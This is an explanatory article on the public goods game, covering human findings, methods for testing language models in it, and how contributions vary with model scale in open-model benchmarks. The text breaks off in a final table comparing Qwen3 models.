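# The public goods game as a test of prosocial behaviour in language models, and how contributions vary with model scale

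## The public goods game and how people play it

Economists use the public goods game to study cooperation in groups. Each player receives money or tokens and decides, privately and at the same time as the others, how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. The game represents situations such as disaster relief or flood defence, where people benefit whether or not they helped to pay.

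Researchers now also give the game to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and use the size of the contribution as a graded measure of how cooperatively a model behaves. Interpreting it requires knowing what the game rewards and how people play it, since models are usually compared with human players.

### Payoffs and the dilemma

Call the sum each player starts with the endowment, *e*. Player *i* puts a contribution *c_i* into the pool, there are *n* players, and the experimenter multiplies the pool by *r*. Player *i* then ends the round with:

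payoff of player *i* = *e* − *c_i* + (*r*/*n*) × (*c_1* + *c_2* + … + *c_n*)

The part before the plus sign is what the player kept, and the rest is an equal share of the multiplied pool. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the formula for games among language models. Economists more often write *r*/*n* as a single number, the marginal per-capita return (MPCR), which is the amount each player receives for each unit contributed.

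A dilemma exists only when the MPCR lies strictly between 1/*n* and 1, as *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) sets out. Each contributed token then returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one token in total to the *n* players. With an MPCR above 1, even a selfish player would contribute everything, and with an MPCR below 1/*n*, contributing would reduce the group's total payoff.

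In a game with four players, an endowment of 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.4, the multiplier is 1.6. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, and each of the other three players also gets 0.4.

| What the players do | Tokens in the pool | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 80 | 32 each |
| All four keep 20 | 0 | 20 each |
| One keeps 20, three contribute 20 | 60 | 44 for the free-rider, 24 for each of the others |
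| One contributes 20, three keep 20 | 20 | 8 for the contributor, 28 for each of the others |

Free-riding means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute. In the table, a player who switches from keeping everything to contributing everything loses 12 tokens, whether the others are generous (44 falls to 32) or not (20 falls to 8). Each token contributed always reduces the player's own payoff by 0.6 tokens, so contributing zero is the dominant strategy, meaning it pays a player best whatever the others do. Four players who all follow it end with 20 tokens each, when they would have had 32 if they had all contributed everything.

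All of this assumes that players care only about their own tokens. If a player instead values someone else's token at some fraction *w* of their own, contributing one token yields 0.4 + 1.2*w*, which exceeds the cost of 1 when *w* is above one half. At an MPCR of 0.8, the threshold drops to one twelfth. Even weak concern for others should therefore produce large contributions at the higher MPCR, so varying the MPCR is a natural way to study why players contribute.

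### Known and unknown endings

The argument for contributing nothing is simplest in a one-shot game, where each player makes a single decision. With several rounds, a player can hope to influence what others do later. But if everybody knows that the tenth round is the last, selfish players contribute nothing in that round, because there are no later rounds to influence. Round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they contribute nothing in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

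Backward induction no longer rules out cooperation when players don't know which round will be the last. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, work through a game with four players and an MPCR of 0.5, in which a die roll after each round gives a five-in-six chance of another. Suppose each player has one token a round, worth a dollar if kept, and everyone contributes until somebody fails to, after which nobody contributes again. Full cooperation pays each player $2 a round. A player who defects gets $2.50 once and $1 a round from then on. Defecting gains the player 50 cents but loses an expected five sixths of a dollar in the next round alone. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no player does better by departing from it alone. Universal free-riding is also an equilibrium, so theory no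 longer predicts a single outcome.

How a public goods game ends seems to matter most close to the end. Anderson and colleagues ran the experiment with 180 students, who received five tokens a round, and contributions started near half in every version. When players knew the game would end after eleven rounds, contributions fell to about 0.5 tokens in the last round. Groups whose ending was decided by a die roll still gave about 2.7 tokens in their eleventh round, although only three of those groups were still playing by then. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, also saw a sharper drop in the final round when players knew it was final, but no consistent difference in cooperation overall.

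Backward induction also assumes that every player is selfish and knows that the others are. In the model in *Cooperation over Finite Horizons*, if some players reciprocate, a selfish player can profit by giving early to keep them giving, and that incentive shrinks as the end approaches. A large contribution in the first of ten rounds is therefore weaker evidence of generosity than the same contribution in a single, anonymous decision.

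### How much people contribute

People contribute far more than zero. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies with 711 groups of participants, and the average contribution was 37.7% of the endowment, according to *Aging and wisdom*, a review of research on economic decisions and age. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) gathered 71 studies with 5,565 participants and found a mean of 40%, though the averages of individual experimental conditions ranged from 11% to 74%. Because that range is so wide, the human average is at best a loose benchmark.

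An average over all rounds also hides the most regular feature of the data, which is that contributions decline. In the experiments reviewed in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), contributions start at 40 to 60% of the endowment, and by the final round 73% of the 1,042 participants contribute nothing. Contributions also decline in almost all of the 15 countries that *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) compares. The decline was gentler in the 134 Honduran villages studied in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), where average contributions fell from a little over 7 to about 6 lempiras, out of a possible 12, over ten rounds. After the third round, however, contributions in these villages split into a low cluster and a high one. The number of people giving nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number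 giving everything barely changed.

Economists have long asked how much of this giving is kindness and how much is confusion about the payoffs.

### The return and the size of the group

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) tested whether larger groups contribute less because they have more members or because each member's share of a given pool tends to shrink as the group grows. They compared groups of four and ten and found that a higher MPCR led to less free-riding, while group size by itself made no significant difference. Larger groups contributed less only when the MPCR fell as the group grew.

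Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100 people in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom played for extra course credit instead of cash. At an MPCR of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no visible difference. In the larger groups, the difference between an MPCR of 0.30 and one of 0.75 no longer affected contributions, which changed with the MPCR only when the experimenters cut it to 0.03. One plausible reason is that larger groups had more to gain from cooperating. At an MPCR of 0.30, full cooperation earned each member of a group of four only 10 cents more per round than universal free-riding, compared with $5.50 in a group of 40.

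Across the studies Fiala and Suetens collected, a rise of 0.1 in the MPCR went with contributions about 4.5 percentage points higher, and group size had no significant effect. But all those studies used repeated play, and the result does not carry over to single decisions. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) had 716 people in Britain and Austria make one decision each, in groups of four, at an MPCR of either 0.4 or 0.8. Contributions stayed between 40 and 50% of the endowment at both values, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect as small as 8 points. A language model that gives the same amount at both MPCRs in a one-shot game would therefore be behaving much as people do, even if it seems not to understand the payoffs.

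### Conditional cooperators and free-riders

An average near 40% may not describe any individual player. To study individual patterns, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used the four-player game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. Each of 44 students first made an ordinary contribution decision, then filled in a table with how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then chose one player in each group whose table would count for real money, so any entry could affect earnings. The students knew they would play only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation, and all of them had first correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs.

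Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others contributed more. Thirteen of the 44, about 30%, were free-riders, who entered zero in every row. Another 14% raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens, then lowered them again. The ordinary decisions averaged 33.5% of the endowment. Later work has found somewhat more conditional cooperators and fewer free-riders. A 2018 review by Thöni and Volk found 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free-riders, according to *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The 2026 paper finds similar shares, 58.4% and 14.0%, among 2,938 players in repeated games, but it classifies players by their first contribution alone, so it can't tell whether they respond to others.

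Conditional cooperation also accounts for the decline. Suppose three players always match the average that the other members of their group gave in the last round, and a fourth never gives. If the three start at 12 tokens, each sees the others averaging 8 and gives 8 next time, then about 5.3, then about 3.6. Their contributions fall even though none of them has become more selfish. Real players' contributions fall faster than this, because most conditional cooperators do not quite match the others. In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, only four students matched exactly, and fewer than 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above what the others gave. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) later tested the explanation directly in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* and concluded that this imperfect matching drives the decline.

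### Punishment

If cooperators contribute less because they have no other way to respond to free-riders, giving them a better way should stop the decline. Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players see what each member of their group had contributed and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and took 10% off the target's earnings for the round; ten points cost 30 tokens. Under the standard assumptions, this option should have changed nothing, because selfish players would never pay to punish and everyone could foresee that.

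The 112 participants played ten rounds with the option and ten without it, in one order or the other. Some stayed with the same partners throughout, while the experimenters reshuffled the rest into new groups every round.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New groups each round, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
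| Same group throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed their whole endowment in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it was removed. Players mainly punished those who contributed less than the rest of the group. In a fixed group, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens below the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost roughly two thirds of the round's earnings. Even a selfish player does better by contributing when the threatened loss is that large, so high contributions in a game with punishment are poor evidence of willingness to give at one's own expense.

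### What a graded contribution records

Much research on cooperation, with people and with language models, instead uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A public goods game has the same structure when it has two players who can contribute only everything or nothing. If each starts with 20 tokens and the MPCR is 0.75, two contributors earn 30 each and two free-riders earn 20 each, while a lone free-rider earns 35 and the lone contributor earns 15. Some studies use a binary version of the public goods game, which keeps the larger group but also limits players to contributing everything or nothing.

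A yes-or-no choice does not show how much a player was willing to give. If the average contribution is 40%, two players in five must have given everything in the binary version, whereas in the graded game everybody might have given 8 tokens out of 20. Isaac and colleagues found that first-round choices in their groups of 100 did not cluster at the two extremes, but by the tenth round 35 to 40% of players gave nothing and another 15 to 20% gave everything. The graded game recorded this gradual polarisation. A single binary decision would also hide the slight shortfall of conditional cooperators, who give perhaps 8 tokens when the others average 10. Asking the same player many times yields a rate of full cooperation, but a player who always wants to give half still cannot express that.

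Restricting the choice may change behaviour as well as the measurement. Struwe and colleagues point out that cooperation rises strongly with the benefits of mutual cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but that it did not in their graded game. They warn against applying findings from one game to the other.

The finer scale makes middling contributions hard to interpret. Ten tokens out of 20 could reflect a deliberate compromise, a hedge against being exploited, or a preference for round numbers. In Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups without punishment, the most common choices after zero were 10 and 5.

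### Kinds of language model

Studies compare language models by how they were trained and how large they are. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever document it is given and has not been trained to follow instructions. Developers make a fine-tuned model by training a base model further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and often on people's preferences or on rewards as well. Some studies call these models "aligned". Ordinary chatbots are fine-tuned models. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

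Labels for types of model vary, and the boundaries between types are not always sharp. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini reasoning models with "traditional" models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which are fine-tuned models, not base models. Some models, such as Qwen3, have an optional deliberation mode. Bin Tareaf (2026) switched it off in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which left one reasoning-trained model among the twelve compared.

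A model's size, or scale, is its number of parameters, which are the weights set during training. Researchers give this number in billions, so the "70B" in Llama-3.3-70B stands for 70 billion parameters.

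## How the game is given to a language model

To run a public goods game with a language model, a researcher writes a prompt that explains the rules, sets the permitted answers, and asks how much the model will contribute, then reads a number from the reply. Researchers repeat this many times because the same model can answer the same question differently. In a game with several rounds, each new prompt also includes the results of earlier rounds.

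### A one-shot prompt and its payoffs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, give a very short prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model. They first tell the model that it is in a game with three other players. Then they ask how much of a $20 endowment it will contribute to a "public account", and require a whole number with no other text. They end with the payoff rule, which is that the player gets whatever it keeps plus half of the total contributed by all participants.

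That last rule fixes the MPCR at 0.5, since every dollar in the account pays 50 cents to each player. With four players, a contributed dollar pays out $2 in total, so the multiplier is 2. If the model contributes *x* and the other three contribute *S* between them, its payoff is

20 − *x* + 0.5 × (*x* + *S*) = 20 − 0.5*x* + 0.5*S*

| What the players do | Model's payoff | Each other player's payoff |
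|---|---|---|
| All four contribute $20 | $40 | $40 |
| All four keep $20 | $20 | $20 |
| The model keeps $20, the others contribute $20 | $50 | $30 |
| The model contributes $20, the others keep $20 | $10 | $30 |

Each dollar contributed costs the model 50 cents, whatever *S* is, and gives the other three players $1.50 in total. Contributing zero is therefore the dominant strategy for a selfish player, but a player who values other people's money more than a third as much as its own should contribute everything.

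To understand the game, the model has to infer from one sentence that the account doubles the money. Zhang and colleagues do not tell it whether the other players are people or programs, whether everyone decides at the same time, whether the group will meet again, or what it should try to achieve. Students in a laboratory can see most of these things for themselves. A researcher cannot tell what the model assumes instead, and two models may make different assumptions. The model also has no real partners, since a one-shot test needs only its own decision.

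### From the reply to a number

The simplest method is to let the model write a reply and have a program search it for the contribution. Bin Tareaf instead requires each model to answer in a fixed format. Any reason the model adds is recorded but not used to determine the contribution.

Zhang and colleagues use the model's probabilities instead of sampling a reply. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word, or a number) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The researchers describe their method for the dictator game, in which one player divides money with a partner who has no say. They take the ten most likely next tokens, discard any that are not legal amounts, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and use them to calculate the average amount.

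Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.6 on "10", 0.2 on "20", 0.1 on "5" and 0.1 on words. Among the numerical answers, the average contribution is (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.9, or about 11.7. This one calculation replaces hundreds of sampled replies, although the model would hardly ever write "11.7". The method is easy to apply to Llama-3.1 because that model treats any number up to 999 as a single token. Many other models split numbers into digits, so "2" and "20" begin with the same token, and a researcher has to calculate the probability of each complete answer.

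Some replies contain no usable number. Counting them as zero makes confusion look like free-riding, while discarding them limits the average to the times the model gave a usable answer. Unusable replies are unlikely to be spread evenly across models. In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023), the early models that gave more indecipherable answers in a dictator game, and did worse at maximising their own payoff in a separate task, were also less likely to share. Low giving by a weak model may therefore partly reflect poor understanding of the task.

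### Sampling temperature

The temperature setting controls how random a sampled reply is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the more likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token. Some programs also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed to reach a given total probability.

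Take a model that would contribute 0, 10 or 20 tokens with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%:

| Setting | Contributes 0 | Contributes 10 | Contributes 20 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 11.0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 15% | 57% | 28% | 11.2 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 13.3 |
| Temperature 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10.0 |

The mean contribution changes only a little, but the free-riders disappear in the last two rows. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compares base models with their fine-tuned versions, uses a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.8. Its models write out a rationale before choosing, so the top-p cut-off applies to every word of the rationale as well as the choice, and its effect on the final choice is hard to predict. Still, studies that sample differently can report different shares of free-riders for the same model.

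### Graded and binary answers

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, use the binary version. Each of four players either contributes 100 points or keeps them, and the researchers double the pool, so the MPCR is 0.5, as in Zhang and colleagues' prompt.

Li and Shirado ran 100 trials per condition to measure the rate of cooperation. A rate measured this way depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model with a 60% probability of contributing and a 40% probability of not contributing would contribute in all 100 trials.

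Models tend to choose round numbers on the graded scale, which makes it coarser in practice. In *PGG-Bench*, lechmazur's benchmark in which five different models play together, contributions cluster at 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, or at percentages such as 50% and 75%. A model may therefore show no response to a small change in the MPCR and then shift its contribution by a quarter of its endowment.

Binary answers are easier to read, and they suit models that struggle to give a number in the right form. But a model may favour one option because of its label or position. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 points, so a binary test needs to present the options in both orders.

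### Later rounds

In these experiments a model retains nothing from one round to the next, so the researcher's program writes a new prompt each round with the rules and a record of what has happened. Bin Tareaf's models play ten rounds in groups of four and see a table of the last five rounds. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), some groups see what each player contributed and others see only the average. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026), models play in pairs and also see their partner's written reasoning, which human players never see.

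The number of past rounds a model sees can greatly affect how much it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of visible past rounds from 0 to 80, in games of up to 500 rounds. In the public goods game, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate fell from 82.6% with two visible rounds to 45.8% with 80. Across the study's games, replacing the real record with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the lost cooperation, so the content of the record mattered as well as its length. Two studies that both report "repeated play" can therefore get different contributions from the same model because one shows it more past rounds.

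The researcher also has to decide what to tell the model about when the game ends. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues tell the models there is a 99% chance of another round, but always stop after 200 rounds without announcing it. Li and Shirado run ten rounds and tell the models only that future interactions are uncertain. They wanted to avoid a drop in contributions in the final round and to keep the models from recognising a repeated game and drawing on training data about it. Because the models in both studies are not told when the program will stop, their behaviour can depend only on the ending described in the prompt.

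Some studies also let earnings accumulate. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, ten players start with 10 tokens each. In each round, they contribute a share of their current wealth, the program triples the pool, and the players divide it. If everyone contributed everything for ten rounds, each player would end with 590,490 tokens. Half of a player's wealth can therefore be far more tokens in the tenth round than in the first, although both count as a 50% contribution.

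### Partners

In self-play, every player is a copy of the same model. This is a convenient way to compare models, but changing the model changes both the player and its partners. Copies of a slightly less generous model also have less generous partners, so a small difference between models can grow over the rounds. A self-play average describes a whole group, so it is a poor guide to how one copy would play with partners that aren't copies of it.

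Mixed groups are closer to situations where different systems interact. Li and Shirado tested groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, and GPT-4o's contributions fell over the rounds when it played with o1. A model's score in a mixed group therefore depends partly on the other models in the group.

Researchers use scripted partners to hold the social environment steady. Hu and colleagues put zero, one or two programs that always contribute everything into groups of ten, and left those programs out of the averages. After ten rounds, they moved each model to a one-shot game with nine supposed strangers to see whether it still contributed. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues went further and showed different models identical records of past play, including records in which everyone contributed, nobody did, or only the model itself did. Researchers can then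 compare how models respond to the same events, which they cannot do with self-play.

| Study | Players and MPCR | Permitted contribution | Rounds | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 players, 0.5 | $0 to $20 | 1 | None actually play |
| Li and Shirado | 4 players, 0.5 | All or nothing | 1 or 10 | None in one-shot play; GPT-4o and o1 in repeated play |
| Bin Tareaf | 4 players, 0.4 | 0 to 20 points | 10 | Copies |
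| Liu and colleagues, *Coopshift* | 3 or 5 players, 0.4 to 0.8 | All or nothing | 1 or 200 | Copies, or scripted records |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 players, 0.3 | Any share of current wealth | 10, then 1 | Copies, some with scripted contributors |
| lechmazur | 5 players, 0.32 | Any part of current balance | 10 | Different models |
| Potter and colleagues | 2 players, 0.65 | An amount of the player's own money | 5 | Every pairing of 23 models |

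### Goals and reasons

The meaning of a contribution depends on what goal, if any, the researcher gives the model. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), models with selfish or competitive role prompts consistently gave nothing in a dictator game, while those with cooperative role prompts did give. Such a test measures whether a model can carry out an assigned role. In both of their studies, Liu and colleagues ask models for the best long-run payoff, and with a 99% chance of another round, a selfish model has good reason to contribute if it expects others to reciprocate. In PGG-Bench, lechmazur tells the models to maximise their tokens relative to the others, so a model that gives little may be following instructions. A prompt with no goal, like the one Zhang and colleagues use, comes closer to testing what a model does by default, but the researcher then has to guess what the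 model was trying to do.

A model writes from left to right, so reasons it gives before its number can change that number, while later reasons can only justify it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues compared models that reasoned first with the same models answering directly. With no past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B earned an average of 1.50 points when it answered directly, which is the payoff from full contribution. When it reasoned first, it earned 1.01, barely more than the 1.00 that everyone gets by keeping everything. With two past rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite pattern, earning 1.00 when it answered directly and 1.35 when it reasoned first. Asking for an explanation is therefore part of the treatment, even when the researcher only wants a record of the model's thinking.

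### The measures

Most studies report the mean contribution as a fraction of the endowment. In repeated play, the first round shows what a model gives before it has seen anyone else's choice. Comparing it with the last round shows whether contributions rose or fell, which an average over all rounds would hide. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models came within 10 percentage points of the human benchmark of half the endowment in the first round, but none came within 10 points of the human figure of 15% in the tenth. Seven models gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same, and only one gave less, as people do.

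Two groups can have the same mean contribution but different shares of free-riders. In the binary version, players contribute either everything or nothing, so the mean contribution determines the share of free-riders.

Hu and colleagues ask each model to predict the others' average contribution before it decides its own, which separates what the model expects from what it is willing to give. If the others give 60% on average, and the model predicts 50% and gives 40%, it has underestimated them by 10 points and given 10 points less than it expected from them. Only the second gap suggests that the model is unwilling to match the group.

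Earnings are a less reliable measure of cooperation. Potter and colleagues use each player's total assets over five rounds as the outcome, in a game that multiplies the pot by 1.3 and splits it between two players. If each player starts a round with $100, two full contributors end with $130 each, but a player who keeps everything while the partner contributes everything ends with $165. Using individual assets as the measure would therefore make the free-rider appear more cooperative. The pair's combined earnings would avoid this problem because they rise with every dollar contributed.

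Variation between runs is usually reported as a standard deviation. In repeated play, a run is one complete game. Thirty games with four players and ten rounds produce 1,200 decisions but only 30 independent results, because players in the same game react to one another. The number after a "±" sign can also describe other kinds of variation, such as the spread across seven families of models in the main comparisons of *Coopshift*.

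### When every run gives the same answer

Language models sometimes vary so little between runs that repeating the game adds almost no information. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half of its endowment in the first and last rounds of all 30 runs, while Qwen3-8B contributed all of it.

A significance test estimates how easily chance could have produced a difference between two sets of results. If one model gives 10 tokens in each of 30 runs and another gives 11, an exact rank test returns a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, even though the difference is one token. This result shows only that the two models answer this particular prompt differently. Running the prompt again repeats the random sampling of the model's output but keeps the wording, the endowment and the order of the rules the same, so 30 identical answers give about as much information as one.

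This problem occurs in Bin Tareaf's data. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly 40% in the first round of every run, yet its contributions rose by 21 points when the prompt set out its persona as a table instead of a sentence. The problem also affects *I*², which estimates the share of variation that comes from real differences between models rather than chance. When chance variation is close to zero, *I*² approaches 100% however small the differences are. Bin Tareaf therefore also reports the spread of the models' averages in the units of the game, and excludes comparisons in which every value is the same.

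A large sample of players can mislead when many of them are copies of the same model. Hu and colleagues analyse 972 language-model players at a temperature of 0. In the first round, all the copies of a model in the same condition read the same rules and hold the same 10 tokens, so they should give nearly identical answers. The statistical analysis gives each game its own baseline, which helps, but there were only three games per condition. Changing the prompt is a better use of computing time than repeating it, because each variation is closer to a new observation than another run would be. For their dictator game, Zhang and colleagues wrote eight variations with different sums and synonyms, and kept only the patterns that held across all of them.

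### Base models

All of this assumes that the model tries to answer the question, but a base model continues text. Given the prompt used by Zhang and colleagues, it might sensibly continue by adding another rule, inventing a second question, or writing a paragraph about public accounts, without stating a contribution.

One solution is a completion prompt, written so that the contribution is the natural next word. The prompt could describe the game and end with "I have decided to contribute $". Adding examples of earlier players' decisions makes the model even more likely to continue with a number, but it may then copy the amounts in the examples.

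A researcher can also read the probabilities of the answer tokens, as Zhang and colleagues do with their fine-tuned model. The base model never has to write a valid answer, because the researcher compares the probabilities of "0", "1" and so on up to "20". These are rescaled to sum to 1 and used to calculate the average contribution. If the legal amounts have only 3% of the probability between them, the average rests on that 3%, and it may mostly reflect which numbers are common in ordinary text. A researcher should report how much probability the legal answers received before rescaling.

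Researchers can also restrict the answer. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues have each model, base or fine-tuned, write a rationale and then choose one of the legal action labels. Every model therefore gives a usable answer in the same format, but it may not have understood the game. The contribution rates of five of the seven base models varied by less than three percentage points across MPCRs from 0.4 to 0.8. Three of these models contributed in more than 98% of decisions, and a fourth in about 48%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between two labels at random.

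These figures are even harder to interpret because they come from repeated play with up to 40 past rounds visible. If the record shows everybody contributing 40 times, a model trained to continue text may contribute simply because that extends the pattern, but a committed cooperator would also contribute. To tell the two apart, a researcher can swap or rename the labels, show a record of mixed behaviour, or ask a control question about payoffs, like those Fischbacher and colleagues required their students to answer before playing. For a base model, the question must be written as a sentence to complete.

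## Contributions compared across model sizes

Measuring the effect of size alone requires models that differ only in their number of parameters, and developers rarely release such models. Researchers usually use a model family instead, a set of models that one developer publishes under one name in several sizes. Bin Tareaf gave the same public goods game to two families from Alibaba, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, and to single models from other developers.

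### Open models from 4B to 32B

The game is part of SILICA, a test suite that Bin Tareaf ran in August 2026 on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Four copies of each model play 30 games of ten rounds. Each copy gets 20 points per round, and the MPCR is 0.4. One model, a 7B version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, finished only one game, so the comparison covers the other eleven.

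| Model | Size | First round | Tenth round | Change, in points of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.15 | 0.00 | −15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.40 | 0.48 | +8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 0.57 | 0.79 | +22 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7B | 0.50 | 0.89 | +39 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 0.53 | 0.79 | +26 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.54 | 0.78 | +24 |
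| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 0.55 | 0.97 | +42 |
| Gemma-2 | 9B | 0.50 | 0.99 | +49 |

In the Qwen3 family, contributions fall as size rises. The 4B and 8B models gave all 20 points in both the first and last rounds, the 14B model gave 10 in both, and the 32B model gave about 3 in the first round and nothing in the last. Earnings fall too. When every player contributes the same fraction *f* of the endowment, each earns 20 + 12*f* points, so in the last round each player earned 32 points in the 4B groups and 20 in the 32B groups.

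The difference appears in the first round, before any copy has seen what the others do, so feedback between copies can't have produced it. Feedback may have helped push the 32B model's average from 0.15 to zero, however. That model's first-round average varied between games with a standard deviation of 0.17, and this variation had disappeared by the tenth round.

Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its 14B model gave more than its 7B model by 17 points of endowment in the first round and by 31 points in the tenth. Both families have few models from which to infer a trend, two in Qwen2.5 and four in Qwen3. If size made no difference and the four first-round values in the Qwen3 family (1.00, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.15) were assigned to the four sizes at random, there would be twelve distinct arrangements. Two of them run in order of size, one rising and one falling, so an ordered pattern would occur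 by chance one time in six.

Across all eleven models, the average tenth-round contribution falls with size, from 0.90 for the two models of about 4B to 0.85 for the six between 7B and 9B, 0.65 for the two 14B models and zero for the 32B model. But every model above 9B is a Qwen, so this table cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of being made by Alibaba. Contributions also differ greatly among models of nearly the same size. Between 7B and 9B, they range from 0.48 for Qwen2.5 to 1.00 for Qwen3, a gap about as large as the one between Qwen3's 8B and 14B models.

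*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* found a similar contrast between model families in a version of the game where the group has to pay in for some time before the pool returns anything. Qwen2.5-7B drifted towards free-riding and its groups stagnated, while Llama3-8B kept contributing until the pool became profitable. In Bin Tareaf's game, Qwen2.5-7B also ended far below an 8B Llama model. A model's family apparently can matter more than a difference of a billion parameters.

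### Comparison with people

The human reference values are 0.50 of the endowment in the first round and 0.15 in the tenth. Bin Tareaf counts a model as equivalent to people if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human value lies entirely within ±0.10, and fixed that margin before the first run. This test is stricter than the usual one, which treats the lack of a significant difference as agreement, so that a model can pass just because the sample is small or noisy.

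Eight of the eleven models pass in the first round. The three that fail are all from the Qwen3 family. The 4B and 8B models give too much, and the 32B model gives too little. The 14B model gives about as much as people do, so this family doesn't get steadily closer to human behaviour as size increases.

A model could also pass without working out the payoffs if it picks the midpoint of any scale, which here is half the endowment. Qwen3-14B, which always contributed 10 points, fits that description. Qwen2.5-7B always contributed 0.40 of its endowment, which was right on the edge of the margin, and a margin of nine percentage points would have excluded it.

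No model passes in the tenth round. The closest are Qwen3-32B, 15 points below the human value, and Qwen2.5-7B, 33 points above it. Bin Tareaf also ran a few simple programs in the same game. Contributions from one of them, a conditional cooperator built on the human findings of Fischbacher and colleagues, fell from 0.48 to 0.07, much as people's do. Those from another, which learned by repeating choices that had paid well, fell by only 0.03. Reproducing the human pattern therefore takes little computation, and the models' failure to do so can't be explained simply by the smaller ones being weak. The human values come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so missing them shows only that a model differs from that population.

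The models also behaved differently from people when Bin Tareaf added punishment. Each player could spend up to 10 points to reduce any other player's earnings, with each point spent removing 3. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a similar option raised contributions sharply. Among the models, it lowered final contributions in four of the nine that could be compared, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment. Contributions generally fell more in models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Model size again had no consistent effect.

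### The same models in the prisoner's dilemma

Bin Tareaf's models also played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the partner gets nothing. In the Qwen3 family, the order of the models nearly reverses:

| Qwen3 model | Contribution in the tenth round of the public goods game | Cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma |
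|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
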